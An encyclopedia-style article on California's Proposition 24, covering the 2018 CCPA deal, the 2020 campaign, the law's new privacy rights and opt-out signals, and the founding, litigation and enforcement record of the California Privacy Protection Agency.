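# Proposition 24 and the Founding of the California Privacy Protection Agency

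## The 2018 privacy law and the campaign for Proposition 24

Proposition 24, formally the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), is a privacy law that California voters approved on 3 November 2020. It amended the state's general privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first state agency in the United States devoted to privacy. The agency has used the public name CalPrivacy since November 2025. One sentence of the measure also required the agency to write rules on automated decisions, which it later did. Both laws began with Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer who sponsored two privacy measures. He withdrew the first in exchange for a bill in the Legislature and took the second to the voters.

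### How a ballot initiative works

A California citizen can write a statute and put it directly to voters. The proponent files a draft with the attorney general, who prepares a title and summary. The proponent then has 180 days to collect voter signatures equal to five percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. That came to 365,880 valid signatures for the 2018 ballot, according to the California Secretary of State's *New Measure Eligible for California's November 2018 Ballot* (2018), and 623,212 for 2020. County officials first check a random sample. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)* explains that a measure qualifies at once if the sample projects more than 110 percent of the required number, and that a projection between 95 and 110 percent triggers a full check.

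Legislators dislike initiatives because, once one passes, they can amend it only by going back to the voters or by meeting conditions written into its text. Since 2014, state law has let proponents withdraw a measure after it has qualified, a change meant to encourage compromise with the Legislature. A proponent with enough money to gather signatures can therefore qualify a fully drafted measure, then offer to withdraw it in exchange for concessions from legislators.

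### The 2018 deal

Mactaggart's interest in privacy began at a party, where he asked a Google engineer whether news stories about data collection were a big deal. As he recalled in KQED's *Prop. 24 Asks*, the engineer told him "you'd be terrified if you knew how much we knew about everybody." He put about $3 million into an initiative. Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer and former CIA analyst, drafted much of its original language.

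Mactaggart chose an opt-out rule, which lets a company collect or sell a person's data until the person objects, over an opt-in rule, which requires the company to ask first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With Prop. 24, California is trying to rewrite the rules of online*, he thought opt-in was too harsh on companies. But his adviser Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, said in The Markup's *Tech on the Ballot* (2020) that Mactaggart had wanted opt-in at first and experts talked him out of it because of the First Amendment. Mactaggart also included a private right of action, which lets an individual sue over a violation without waiting for a public authority to act, at $1,000 per violation.

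Bollag (2018) reported for the Associated Press that by May 2018 the campaign had submitted 625,000 signatures, and Google, AT&T and other companies were paying for an opposition campaign. The opposing committee raised $2.15 million. Legislators, who had let a privacy bill stall the year before under pressure from the same industry, now had days to pass one. Gizmodo's *California has 48 hours to pass this privacy bill* quotes the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hannah-Beth Jackson, who at a hurried hearing that June called the situation a "Hobson's choice" between passing the bill and letting the initiative go to the ballot. Both houses passed the CCPA unanimously. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 June 2018, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure the same day.

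The CCPA, which took effect in January 2020, gave Californians the right to find out what personal information a business held about them, have it deleted, and tell the business not to sell it. Businesses needed opt-in consent to sell the information of consumers under 16. The law generally covered businesses with more than $25 million in annual revenue, those that bought, sold or shared the data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year, and those that earned half their revenue from selling personal data. Penalties ran to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional. Only the state Department of Justice could seek them, and only if the business had failed to fix the problem within 30 days of a warning, according to the Legislative Analyst in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2020).

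That 30-day grace period was one of the concessions. The biggest was giving up the general right to sue. Mactaggart told IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers, that many industry people had said some version of "we hate your private right of action" but objected to little else. The CCPA kept only a right to sue over data breaches, for $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, or actual damages if those were higher. The initiative would also have barred companies from treating people differently for using their rights, whereas the CCPA let companies offer payments or discounts in exchange for data. The initiative had counted sharing data for another company's commercial purposes as a sale, but the CCPA used a narrower definition, closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. Ross saw the problem immediately, because most of the companies she had in mind shared data and did not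 sell it.

Ross did not want to withdraw the initiative, but the campaign's other two leaders outvoted her, and its bylaws required her to sign the withdrawal. Mactaggart told IAPP that he preferred the bill to his own initiative, but he changed his mind within about a year.

### Why Mactaggart went back to the voters

Part of the reason was a clause on "service providers," companies that process data on another business's behalf. The CCPA did not treat a transfer to a service provider as a sale, so advertising firms could keep passing data along a chain as long as each signed a contract describing its work as a service. Ross had been right to complain about the definition of a sale. According to Consumer Reports, Google and Facebook had simply declared that consumers could not opt out of their data collection on other websites.

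Consumer Reports counted more than a dozen industry bills in the 2019 legislative session to weaken the CCPA before it took effect. Mactaggart told Courthouse News that business had looked at the law "just as a speed bump." Most of the bills failed, but Soltani said exemptions for insurers and carmakers were among those that passed. He also described a small amendment that was nearly adopted without any advocate noticing. It would have exempted companies that deal with consumers directly and also collect data about them through other firms' sites. Attempts to strengthen the law also failed, including one to widen the right to sue.

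He also thought the attorney general's office was too small to police the internet. *California's Proposition 24*, an analysis by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group in Washington, put the office's budget for enforcing the CCPA at about $4.5 million a year. Proposition 24 would guarantee a new agency at least $10 million.

State Senator Robert Hertzberg, who had brokered the 2018 deal, had hoped for a broader bill in 2019 but watched the talks turn into "interest group after interest group" guarding its own piece. Mactaggart consulted him before filing the new initiative in September 2019, according to CapRadio's *Californians could decide next fall whether to expand the state's sweeping new* (2019). Hertzberg doubted that the initiative could overcome industry opposition in the Legislature. In Piedmont Exedra's *Californians may get to vote on expanded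 privacy rights*, he said, "There is no reason to negotiate." Mactaggart had come to the same view. In the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed 2020 ballot measure would tighten California data privacy law* (2019), he called the 2018 law a beachhead and said he wanted "a new high-water mark that can't be undone."

The measure nearly missed the ballot. The campaign turned in 930,983 signatures on 4 May 2020, but the counties had until 26 June to check a random sample of them, a day after the cutoff for the November election. The campaign sued, a judge ordered the counties to finish by 25 June, and the initiative qualified on 24 June.

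### The arguments of 2020

Most of the opposition that followed came from people who wanted more privacy. In 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had joined ten other organisations in a letter asking Mactaggart to strengthen his draft. A year later the signatories disagreed on Proposition 24. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Consumer Reports backed it, while the ACLU's California affiliates, Consumer Action and Media Alliance opposed it. EFF took no side, calling the measure "a mixed bag of partial steps backwards and forwards."

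The other supporters included Consumer Watchdog, the California NAACP and Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley law professor who had advised on the 2018 initiative. Ross led a campaign against her former ally, with the Consumer Federation of California, the League of Women Voters of California and the California Nurses Association on her side. The state Republican Party and some progressive Democratic clubs also opposed Proposition 24. EPIC stayed neutral, though it regarded a dedicated agency as a major step forward.

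Proposition 24 kept the opt-out model rather than switching to opt-in, which the ACLU of Northern California and EFF considered its great missed opportunity. EFF argued that most people never change the default settings on their devices, so a right that depends on their doing so will mostly go unused. Mactaggart replied that opt-in might not survive in court, citing a 2011 Supreme Court decision against a Vermont opt-in requirement. His practical answer was the opt-out preference signal, a browser or phone setting that tells every site the user visits not to sell or share their data. Soltani was already helping to organise one, the Global Privacy Control.

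The two neutral groups disagreed about how the measure treated such signals. EFF read it as letting a business choose between obeying the signal and posting a "Do Not Sell" link. EPIC thought that businesses would still have to respect opt-out requests, and could drop the link only if they honoured the signal without charging the user, degrading the site or showing notices. Hoofnagle told CalMatters that companies disliked posting the link so much that they would be drawn to the signal anyway. But even on EPIC's reading, users would have to find the setting and turn it on, and EPIC conceded that most internet users did not know it existed. The signal therefore made opting out much easier without resolving EFF's objection about defaults.

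EFF criticized the lack of a private right to sue, arguing that no agency will ever have the resources to pursue every violation and that any agency can fall under the influence of the businesses it regulates. Mactaggart had given up that right in his bargain with the Legislature and told the Los Angeles Times he felt he "had sort of given my word." He added that district and city attorneys would be able to bring cases alongside the new agency. Soltani said companies regarded the right to sue as "essentially nuclear," and he did not expect any legislature to pass it.

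A promise to legislators was a reason for Mactaggart but hardly one for voters, and Soltani's point was about legislatures, which this measure bypassed. The supporters' case rests on the extra public enforcement, which was real. Both campaigns blurred the issue. Consumer Watchdog's director promised "stronger rights to personally enforce privacy laws," but the measure only slightly widened the existing right to sue over breaches. In their voter guide rebuttal, opponents said Proposition 24 restricted people from enforcing their rights in court, but the 2018 deal had already imposed that restriction.

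The CCPA allowed businesses to charge different prices to people who opted out, within limits tied to the value of their data. Proposition 24 added express protection for loyalty programmes. EFF warned that a shop could then withhold a discount from anyone who refused to let it record their purchases and profit from sharing the records, and that the people most likely to accept would be those who needed the money. Jacob Snow of the ACLU of Northern California expected Black and Latino families and the elderly to be harmed most.

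Supporters answered that the CCPA already permitted pay-for-privacy. Soltani pointed out that a business could charge no more than it would have earned from the data, under terms that were not "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious." He added that news sites might close if they had to serve everyone free on equal terms. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, welcomed the idea of paying people for their data. The most useful assessment is probably that of Consumer Reports, which objected to pay-for-privacy on principle but concluded that Proposition 24 did not meaningfully change the rule. EFF disagreed. It read the loyalty clause as an exemption from the CCPA's limit on price differences and noted that the measure extended permitted incentives from the sale of data to its sharing. The dispute was therefore about how far the measure widened a practice the CCPA already allowed,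 a much narrower issue than opponents suggested when they wrote of "freeway express lanes for the wealthy" in their ballot argument.

Many supporters cared less about the measure's details than about its requirement that later amendments serve consumer privacy. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought this was exactly the wrong way to handle a complicated subject, because legislators would probably stop trying to improve a law they could barely change.

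### Money, silence and the vote

Mactaggart supplied nearly all the money. He gave the yes campaign $6.50 million, and it spent $6.53 million, about two thirds of it on gathering signatures, according to Ballotpedia's final figures. The opposing committees reported raising $34,440 and spending $174,289. Technology companies gave nothing to either side. On the same ballot, Uber, Lyft and other app companies put nearly $200 million into Proposition 22, which concerned the status of their drivers.

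Ross, who had hoped for industry money, took the silence as a sign that the companies had privately got what they wanted from Mactaggart. Some evidence supported her view. In December 2019 the Civil Justice Association of California (2019), a business group, wrote to thank him for working with "a broad swath of the business and technology communities" on the text. Jim Halpert, a lawyer who advised companies on privacy, told KQED that the new language dealt with some of the practical problems behind the industry's 2019 bills. But the Internet Association, whose members included Facebook, Google and Amazon, testified against the initiative in the summer of 2020, which counts against Ross's view.

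Mactaggart said that companies facing antitrust cases could not risk being seen spending money against privacy. Facebook had already been publicly criticized for funding the opposition in 2018. Advertisers did oppose the measure, but they were also worried about the pandemic. A vice president of their trade group, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, told the Los Angeles Times that "survival" came first. The companies probably disliked the measure but could tolerate it, and saw no way to fight it without looking worse.

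Proposition 24 passed with 9,384,625 votes to 7,305,431, or 56.23 percent, according to the certified count in the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020). Almost 60 percent of voters in Los Angeles County supported it. San Francisco was the only one of the nine Bay Area counties to vote no, by a margin of fewer than 8,000 votes.

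## What Proposition 24 changed in the privacy law

Voters approved *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), which amended the CCPA section by section. Most changes gave consumers more protection, but a few narrowed the law's scope.

### New rights over personal information

Proposition 24 gave people the right to correct information a business holds about them, which the CCPA had not done. A business that receives a correction request must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to fix the error, normally within 45 days. How much it has to do depends on the kind of information and what the business uses it for. EPIC pointed out that businesses still have no duty to check their records unprompted, so a mistake can stay in a file until the person it concerns discovers it.

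Proposition 24 also expanded the right to delete. The CCPA had required a business to erase its own records and direct its service providers to do the same. The business must now also notify every company to which it sold or shared the information, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But the right still covered only information the business had collected from the consumer, not information it had bought or obtained elsewhere.

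The CCPA had no separate category for especially private data. Proposition 24 created one, "sensitive personal information," which includes:

- social security, driver's licence and passport numbers
- account logins combined with a password
- location to within 1,850 feet
- race, religion and union membership
- the contents of private messages
- genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone
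- information about health, sex life or sexual orientation

A person can tell a business to use their sensitive personal information only as needed to provide the service an average customer would expect, and for a few other purposes such as security. A weather app could still use someone's location for the forecast, but not to build an advertising profile. The right does not apply if the business collects or processes the data without trying to infer anything about the person. EPIC regretted that people would have to opt out even for sensitive information.

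### From "sale" to "sharing"

The CCPA let people opt out only of sales, which it defined as transfers "for monetary or other valuable consideration." Suppose someone looks at running shoes on a shopping site that carries code from an advertising network. The code records the page and an identifier for the shopper's browser. When the same browser later opens a news site that works with the network, the network recognises it and shows an advertisement for the shoes. The shopping site has passed on browsing data without being paid for it.

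If the shopper had opted out under the CCPA, the site could have argued that it received nothing of value for the data, although a court might have counted the network's services as "other valuable consideration." The site could also have signed a contract making the network its service provider, because the CCPA listed advertising and marketing among the services a provider could perform.

Proposition 24 addressed both arguments. It extended the opt-out to "sharing," which means passing personal information to a third party for "cross-context behavioral advertising," whether or not money changes hands. Such advertising targets people based on what they do across different companies' sites, apps and services. The measure also excluded this advertising from the work a service provider may do, so a site can no longer avoid the opt-out by signing a service-provider contract with the network.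 The shopper in the example can now click "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information," and the site must stop sending the network data for those advertisements. Courts and the agency must also disregard any series of transactions that a company arranges to avoid the definitions of "sell" and "share."

The shopping site may still advertise the shoes to her on its own pages, based on what she did there. The network may still place shoe advertisements beside an article about marathons. Proposition 24 restricted tracking across companies but largely left alone a company's use of its own records. This probably favours businesses that already have a lot of customers and data.

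### Limits, thresholds and penalties

All these rights require the consumer to act, which was EFF's main complaint about opt-out, but section 1798.100(c) restricts businesses whether or not the consumer does anything. Under the CCPA, a business could generally collect what it liked if it disclosed what it was collecting and why, and could use the data for a new purpose after giving a new notice. Proposition 24 requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. A torch app that copies its users' contact lists would have trouble meeting that test. Businesses must also disclose how long they keep each category of information, or how they decide, and may not keep it longer than reasonably necessary.

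This could be the most important change in the measure, but how much it limits collection depends on enforcement. Businesses choose their own purposes, so if the regulator accepts a broadly worded one, most collection will count as necessary. EPIC also noted that consumers still had no right to refuse collection outright.

EPIC found that some of the new definitions weakened the law. The CCPA had exempted publicly available information, which meant government records. Proposition 24 extended this exemption to anything a business reasonably believes the consumer or "widely distributed media" made public. EPIC warned that companies could compile profiles by scanning the web, as the facial recognition company Clearview AI had reportedly done. But the exemption does not extend to biometric information collected without the person's knowledge, so it would not cover faceprints that a company secretly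 made to identify people. It could still cover names and other details that appear alongside photographs.

Proposition 24 also took some smaller businesses out of the law by raising the CCPA's threshold from 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year to 100,000 consumers or households. Devices no longer count, so a customer with a phone, a laptop and a tablet is not counted three times. Nor does information that a business merely received for its own commercial purposes. A business below the new threshold can still be covered under the CCPA's revenue tests, one of which now counts income from sharing personal information as well as from selling it.

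Proposition 24 ended businesses' guaranteed 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. EPIC had called that grace period a loophole that a company could use once for each type of violation. The agency may still give a business time, taking into account whether the business meant to break the law and whether it had started fixing the problem before hearing from the agency. Consumers must still give a business 30 days' notice before suing for the fixed damages available after a data breach, but the business can no longer escape the suit by improving its security after the breach.

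Proposition 24 kept the maximum fines the same but extended the higher one, $7,500 per intentional violation, to unintentional violations involving anyone the business actually knows is under 16.

The provisions of Proposition 24 that created and funded the agency and authorised new regulations took effect on 16 December 2020. Most of the rest took effect on 1 January 2023 and, apart from the right of access, applied only to information collected since the start of 2022. The new provisions could not be enforced until 1 July 2023, and the old CCPA rules stayed in force until then. The measure also extended an exemption for most information about employees and job applicants until 1 January 2023.

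### The opt-out preference signal

An opt-out preference signal spares people from opting out of each site separately. With the Global Privacy Control, the browser adds a short piece of code to each page request and sets a value that the page's scripts can read.

During the campaign, EFF and EPIC disagreed about whether businesses would have to obey opt-out signals, and each could find support in the text. One clause lets a business "elect" between posting opt-out links and honouring the signal. Another requires a business to comply with an opt-out that someone sends on the consumer's behalf, including by signal, whichever option it has chosen. The agency's regulations follow EPIC's reading. Every business that sells or shares personal information must honour a valid signal, and its choice affects only whether it must also post the links.

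The California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) sets out what a business must do when it receives such a signal. It must stop selling and sharing data linked to the browser or device, including any pseudonymous profile, within 15 business days. If the visitor has logged in, the opt-out covers the whole account. If the signal contradicts a setting the visitor chose earlier on the site, the business must follow the signal, although it may ask for consent to override it. The site must also show that it has processed the request.

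The attorney general's first CCPA settlement, with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022, established that businesses must treat the signal as a valid opt-out. Later settlements with Healthline Media and Disney also concerned the signal. The agency settled with PlayOn Sports and the farm-supply retailer Tractor Supply after both companies failed to honour it. At least a dozen states, including California, now require businesses to recognise such signals.

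The California Privacy Protection Agency now wants to tighten the rules on opt-out preference signals. In August 2026 its board voted 4–0 to have staff prepare amendments, according to the law firm WSGR. The agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) scheduled the board to consider the draft on 6 November and decide whether to begin formal rulemaking. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026) names the Global Privacy Control as an example of a valid signal. If a loyalty programme requires members to let the business sell or share their data, the draft would allow the business to ask a member who sends a signal to confirm that they want to leave the programme. If the member does not confirm, the business could ignore the signal for that programme.

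Formal rulemaking began on 4 December. CalPrivacy (2026) described a proposal that would require businesses to honour the opt-out signal before they load any technology used to sell or share data. At present, a page can start sending data to advertisers before it processes the visitor's opt-out. The amendments would also clarify how the signal applies to cookie syncing, in which companies match their separate identifiers for the same browser. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

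In *Development of Opt-Out Preference Signal regulations* (2025), the Network Advertising Initiative, an advertising trade group, supported the agency's plan for new rules but asked that signals be comprehensible and represent "authentic consumer choices." That request matters because of EFF's point about defaults. If browsers sent the signal unless users turned it off, an opt-out system would work much like an opt-in one. But Proposition 24 directed that the signal be "free of defaults constraining or presupposing that intent," which seems to rule out such a default.

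A 2025 law, AB 566, goes about as far as that wording allows. From 1 January 2027, browser makers must include a built-in setting that sends the signal to every site (National Law Review, 2025). Users will no longer need to install a special browser or extension, but they will still have to turn the setting on.

### What the Legislature may change

AB 566 also had to satisfy section 25 of Proposition 24, which limits how the Legislature may amend the law. A bill needs only a simple majority in each house and the governor's signature, but it must be "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the measure. The purposes listed in section 3 include giving "attention to the impact on business and innovation," but section 3 also provides that amendments must not "compromise or weaken consumer privacy." A change that fails this test needs voter approval.

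The limit covers the new provisions and every part of the CCPA that the measure amended or reenacted, including wording it left unchanged. Much of the 2018 law therefore gained a protection it had never had. Section 25 also voided any conflicting legislation enacted after 1 January 2020, which stopped the Legislature from weakening the law before the initiative reached the ballot.

Goldman expected legislators to leave the law alone. He argued in the SF Chronicle's *Prop. 24 is the wrong policy approach, at the wrong time* that almost any amendment would lead to long and costly lawsuits over whether the Legislature had the power to pass it. He also thought it was too early to fix the rules in place, because the CCPA had been in force for less than a year and nobody yet knew which parts worked. EPIC saw the limit on amendments as a floor under privacy rights, which would spare privacy groups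 from having to fight industry bills every session as they had in 2019.

Legislators have continued to revise the law since Proposition 24. AB 566 includes a declaration that it furthers the proposition's purposes, according to Plural Policy's bill summary (2025). A court would not have to accept that declaration, but legislators can use such language to prepare for the kind of lawsuit Goldman had in mind. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that SB 923, a 2026 bill, extends the right to delete to information a business has collected about a consumer from other sources, which closes the gap that Proposition 24 had left.

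Goldman was therefore wrong about amendments in general, but these were easy cases because both bills added protection. His objection is stronger for a rule that costs a lot and achieves little. Legislators could repeal such a rule only by arguing that repeal serves consumer privacy, or by asking the voters.

The floor set by Proposition 24 does not cover California's wiretap law, which the measure did not amend. Businesses faced lawsuits under that law over website tracking. In 2026 the Legislature passed SB 690, which ended private suits under the part of the law dealing with devices that record whom a person communicates with. The change gave businesses relief from privacy suits without amending the CCPA.

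Section 25 also does not bind Congress. Under section 30, Proposition 24 does not apply where federal law preempts it or conflicts with it, so a federal privacy statute could override some or all of the CCPA. The White House has favoured a lighter approach than California's. In late September 2026, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding which of the year's AI and privacy bills to sign, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal policy that relies on industry self-regulation. Such a policy does not override a state statute unless Congress, or a federal agency using powers Congress gave it, turns it into binding law.

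## How the agency was designed and how it started in 2021

Under the CCPA, the attorney general's office wrote and enforced the regulations on top of its other work. Section 24 of *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* created an agency to take over the rulemaking and gave it power to investigate and fine businesses itself. The attorney general kept the power to sue.

### The board and its money

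A five-member board runs the agency. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Under the measure, they should choose Californians with expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights. Members may serve up to eight consecutive years and earn $100 per day of official work, adjusted for the cost of living. Four of the first five members had other jobs.

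The board hires an executive director to manage the staff. It can let the director or the chair act for it between meetings, but the members themselves must vote on regulations and on the outcome of enforcement cases.

Several rules protect the agency from pressure. Even the governor appoints only two of the five board members. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone. For a year after leaving, they may not work for a business that faced an enforcement case while they served or in the five years before their appointment. For two years after leaving, they may not accept pay to represent anyone in a matter before the agency.

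The agency's guaranteed funding is probably its strongest protection. A legislature can usually weaken an agency it dislikes by cutting its budget, but Proposition 24 itself appropriated $5 million for 2020–21 and $10 million for every year after that, adjusted for the cost of living. Legislators can add to that sum, but section 25's limit on amendments makes it hard for them to reduce it.

The agency also had little to gain from imposing large fines. As passed, the measure sent fines to a Consumer Privacy Fund, which first covered the costs of the courts and the attorney general. The state was to invest 91 percent of the remainder and put the earnings into its general budget. The agency received the other 9 percent but could use it only for grants for privacy, children's education and work against data breaches.

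The design protects individual members much less than it protects the agency's existence and basic budget. Members serve "at the pleasure of their appointing authority," so a governor who disliked a vote could immediately dismiss two of them without giving a reason. This undermines the ban on taking instructions, because a member may know without being told which vote would lead to dismissal. Spreading the appointments among four authorities also matters less when one party controls all of them, as Democrats did in 2021. The limits on later employment leave a large gap as well, because a member can go straight to a technology company that the agency regulates, provided the company has not faced an enforcement case.

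### How a case proceeds

Anyone can start a case by filing a sworn complaint, and the agency can also open one on its own. It may decline to investigate, or give the business time to fix the problem, but it must tell the complainant in writing what it decided and why.

If the agency goes ahead, it must decide whether there is probable cause to believe that the business broke the law. The business gets at least 30 days' notice, a summary of the evidence and the right to attend with a lawyer. This stage is private unless the business asks in writing for it to be public. The agency must serve the notice within five years of the violation, but it has longer if the business fraudulently concealed what it did.

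A finding of probable cause leads to a formal hearing under the state's Administrative Procedure Act. If an administrative law judge hears the case, the agency may reject the judge's proposed decision but must explain why in writing. When the agency finds a violation, it can fine the business and order it to stop. The maximum fines, originally $2,500 or $7,500 per violation, rise with inflation every other year. If each ignored opt-out counts as one violation, 400 of them could bring a $1 million fine at the original $2,500 maximum. When the agency finds no violation, it must publish a declaration to that effect.

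The business can then challenge the decision in court, but a judge can overturn it only if the agency abused its discretion, not merely because the judge would have decided the case differently. This gives businesses a reason to settle, and many do. The agency's enforcement staff negotiate a "stipulated" order with the company, and the board decides whether to approve it.

### The attorney general's priority

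The attorney general can take over a case from the agency. If the attorney general asks, the agency must halt its investigation or action, and it may resume only if the attorney general decides not to pursue the matter. The measure does not require the attorney general to give a reason, and it sets no deadline for that decision.

The attorney general can sue a business for a violation only until the agency issues an order or decision against that business for the same violation. No business has to pay both an administrative fine and a civil penalty for one violation.

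These rules prevent two regulators from punishing the same conduct twice, but they also leave the agency less independent of the attorney general than of anyone else. The attorney general appoints a board member, had to lend the agency staff until it hired its own, and supplied the lawyers who defended it in its first big lawsuit. The agency has also worked with Attorney General Rob Bonta and several district attorneys to secure a $12.75 million penalty from General Motors in May 2026 over its sharing of data from connected cars.

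### A board without a staff

Proposition 24 allowed 90 days for the first appointments. State leaders announced them on 17 March 2021, just as that period ran out. The California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021) gives the members' backgrounds:

- Jennifer Urban, the chair, taught law at Berkeley and directed policy work at its technology law clinic. Governor Newsom appointed her.
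- Christopher Thompson, Newsom's other choice, handled government relations for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics and had been a chief of staff in the US Senate.
- Angela Sierra, the attorney general's choice, had spent 33 years at the state Department of Justice, where she oversaw its privacy unit.
- Lydia de la Torre, the Senate's choice, taught privacy law at Santa Clara University and was leaving a law firm to join the board.
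- Vinhcent Le, the Speaker's choice, worked on consumer privacy and algorithmic bias at the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group.

The announcement called all five experts in privacy, technology and consumer rights, although it listed no privacy work for Thompson.

The agency was the first state body devoted to privacy that could both write binding rules and issue fines. Attorney General Xavier Becerra described it as the first in the country dedicated to protecting Californians' privacy rights, but California had opened an Office of Privacy Protection two decades earlier. That office, which had neither power, advised consumers and recommended good practices to businesses until the state closed it in the early 2010s.

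The board first met on 14 June 2021, over Zoom, when the agency had no employees. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) for that day list four borrowed officials, including an analyst from a state council on homelessness, who moderated the meeting, and the chief counsel of the Cannabis Control Appeals Panel. Philip Laird and Tiffany Garcia, from the state's Business, Consumer Services and Housing Agency, explained how to make regulations and hire people. Sierra expected the agency to have about 50 employees eventually. Garcia thought the executive director would earn between $11,000 and $14,000 a month, and de la Torre pointed out that private employers could pay far more.

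California's open meetings law slowed the work. As IAPP explained, three members could discuss the agency's business together only at a meeting announced ten days in advance, so the board divided its preparatory work among two-member advisory subcommittees. It also let Urban handle daily administration until the agency had a director. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Additional Meeting Materials* (2021), she still needed the board's approval to fill the most senior posts.

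In early September the board approved a public call for comments on the regulations it had to write, with a deadline of 8 November. On 24 September it appointed Ashkan Soltani, Mactaggart's former adviser, as executive director. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) for October record a 3–2 vote for his appointment, with Thompson and de la Torre against. Both welcomed him warmly and said there had been other talented candidates.

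Urban called Soltani one of the "architects" of both the CCPA and Proposition 24, and saw this as an advantage. He knew the law well, but he had also helped to organise the Global Privacy Control, and would now lead the agency whose rules determined how businesses had to respond to it. In October the board split along the same lines over how freely he could hire. Thompson and de la Torre wanted the board to approve his choice of general counsel, but the majority let him make most appointments himself.

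### "Earlier" or "later"

The board also had to work out when it could make rules. Section 21 of Proposition 24 transferred that power from the attorney general on 1 July 2021 or six months after the agency gave notice that it was ready, whichever was "later." Section 24 used "earlier" for the same transfer. Under the "earlier" wording, the agency would acquire the power on 1 July 2021 even if it had no staff, while under the "later" wording it had to give notice and wait six months. A business could have challenged any rule issued between the two dates by arguing that the wrong body had made it.

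At the June meeting, Laird saw no disadvantage in sending the notice immediately. De la Torre doubted that an agency without an executive director was ready to make rules, and the board put off the decision. The Legislature then passed AB 694, which changed "earlier" to "later" and became law in October. The board voted 5–0 on 18 October to give notice. In its letter of 21 October, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2021) told the attorney general that it was prepared to take over rulemaking, so the power passed to the agency on 21 April 2022.

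Sending the notice in June would have moved the transfer up to December 2021, but the delay probably mattered little. Laird had explained that the board could begin work on regulations without formal authority. It needed that authority only to submit the finished text to the Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations before they take effect. To meet the statutory deadline of 1 July 2022, the board would have to submit the text by about mid-May, and the transfer came before then.

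The staff shortage was a much bigger problem. In October 2021 the agency had only just hired its director, and a retired lawyer from the Department of Motor Vehicles was filling in as general counsel. Regulations with an economic impact above $50 million also require a formal assessment. The agency had to find a contractor for the assessment through open bidding, and the Department of Finance could then take up to 60 days to review it. Board members were already discussing what to do if they missed the deadline, including asking the Legislature to change it.

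### The missed deadline and the Chamber of Commerce suit

The agency finalised its first set of regulations on 29 March 2023, almost nine months after the 1 July 2022 deadline, and they covered only part of what Proposition 24 required. The measure's date for starting enforcement was still 1 July 2023, so businesses had three months to comply with the new rules instead of the year they would have had under the original timetable.

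The California Chamber of Commerce sued in March 2023, arguing that voters had intended a gap between final rules and enforcement, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Appeals Court Allows Immediate Enforcement of CPRA Regulations*. *Sac Court* (2023), in the Chamber's newsletter CalChamber Alert, adds its argument that it would be unfair for the state to enforce a law against businesses that do not yet know the rules.

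Judge James Arguelles of the Sacramento Superior Court agreed on 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement could begin, and ruled that the agency could not enforce any regulation until a year after that regulation became final. According to Jenner & Block's *California Consumer Privacy Act Rules*, he reasoned that the law had required the rules by July 2022 and prohibited enforcement until a year later, so the agency's lateness should not shorten the interval. The agency therefore could not enforce the first set of regulations until 29 March 2024.

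The agency appealed to a higher state court and won unanimously on 9 February 2024. Justice Duarte wrote the opinion in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024). Inside Privacy's *California Appeals Court Vacates Enforcement Delay of CPPA Regulations* quotes the opinion's central point, that no "explicit and forceful language" in the law required a year's delay.

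The appeals court had the better reading of the text. Proposition 24 gives a calendar date for enforcement and does not require a set period between final rules and enforcement. The same section also contains an older clause, from 2018, that tied the start of CCPA enforcement to the publication of final rules, so the drafters had a model for such a link and did not use it. Still, the Chamber had a reasonable complaint, because the agency missed its deadline and businesses lost the preparation time.

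By then the ruling brought enforcement of the first regulations forward by only seven weeks. The ruling mattered more for later regulations. Foley & Lardner's *California state appeals court restores California Privacy Protection Agency's power* warned businesses that they might get much less than a year to prepare for future rules, including those on automated decisions. The California Chamber of Commerce asked the state Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for Review* (2024) named the agency's board members as respondents, including Alastair Mactaggart, who had created the agency.

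### The agency in late 2026

Mactaggart is still on the board. The California Privacy Protection Agency's agenda for November 2026 lists him with Urban, Jill Hamer, Drew Liebert and Nicole Ozer. Urban is the only original member left, and she must leave in 2029 because of the eight-year limit. Tom Kemp is now executive director. Laird and Garcia, who were on loan in June 2021, have become the agency's general counsel and chief deputy director.

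The largest recent fine that the agency imposed itself came on 10 November 2026. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), FedEx agreed to pay $2.975 million. Enforcement staff alleged that the company had denied selling or sharing personal information while taking part in advertising that tracked people across different companies' sites. The board also found that FedEx had ignored opt-out signals and that its cookie controls did not work properly.

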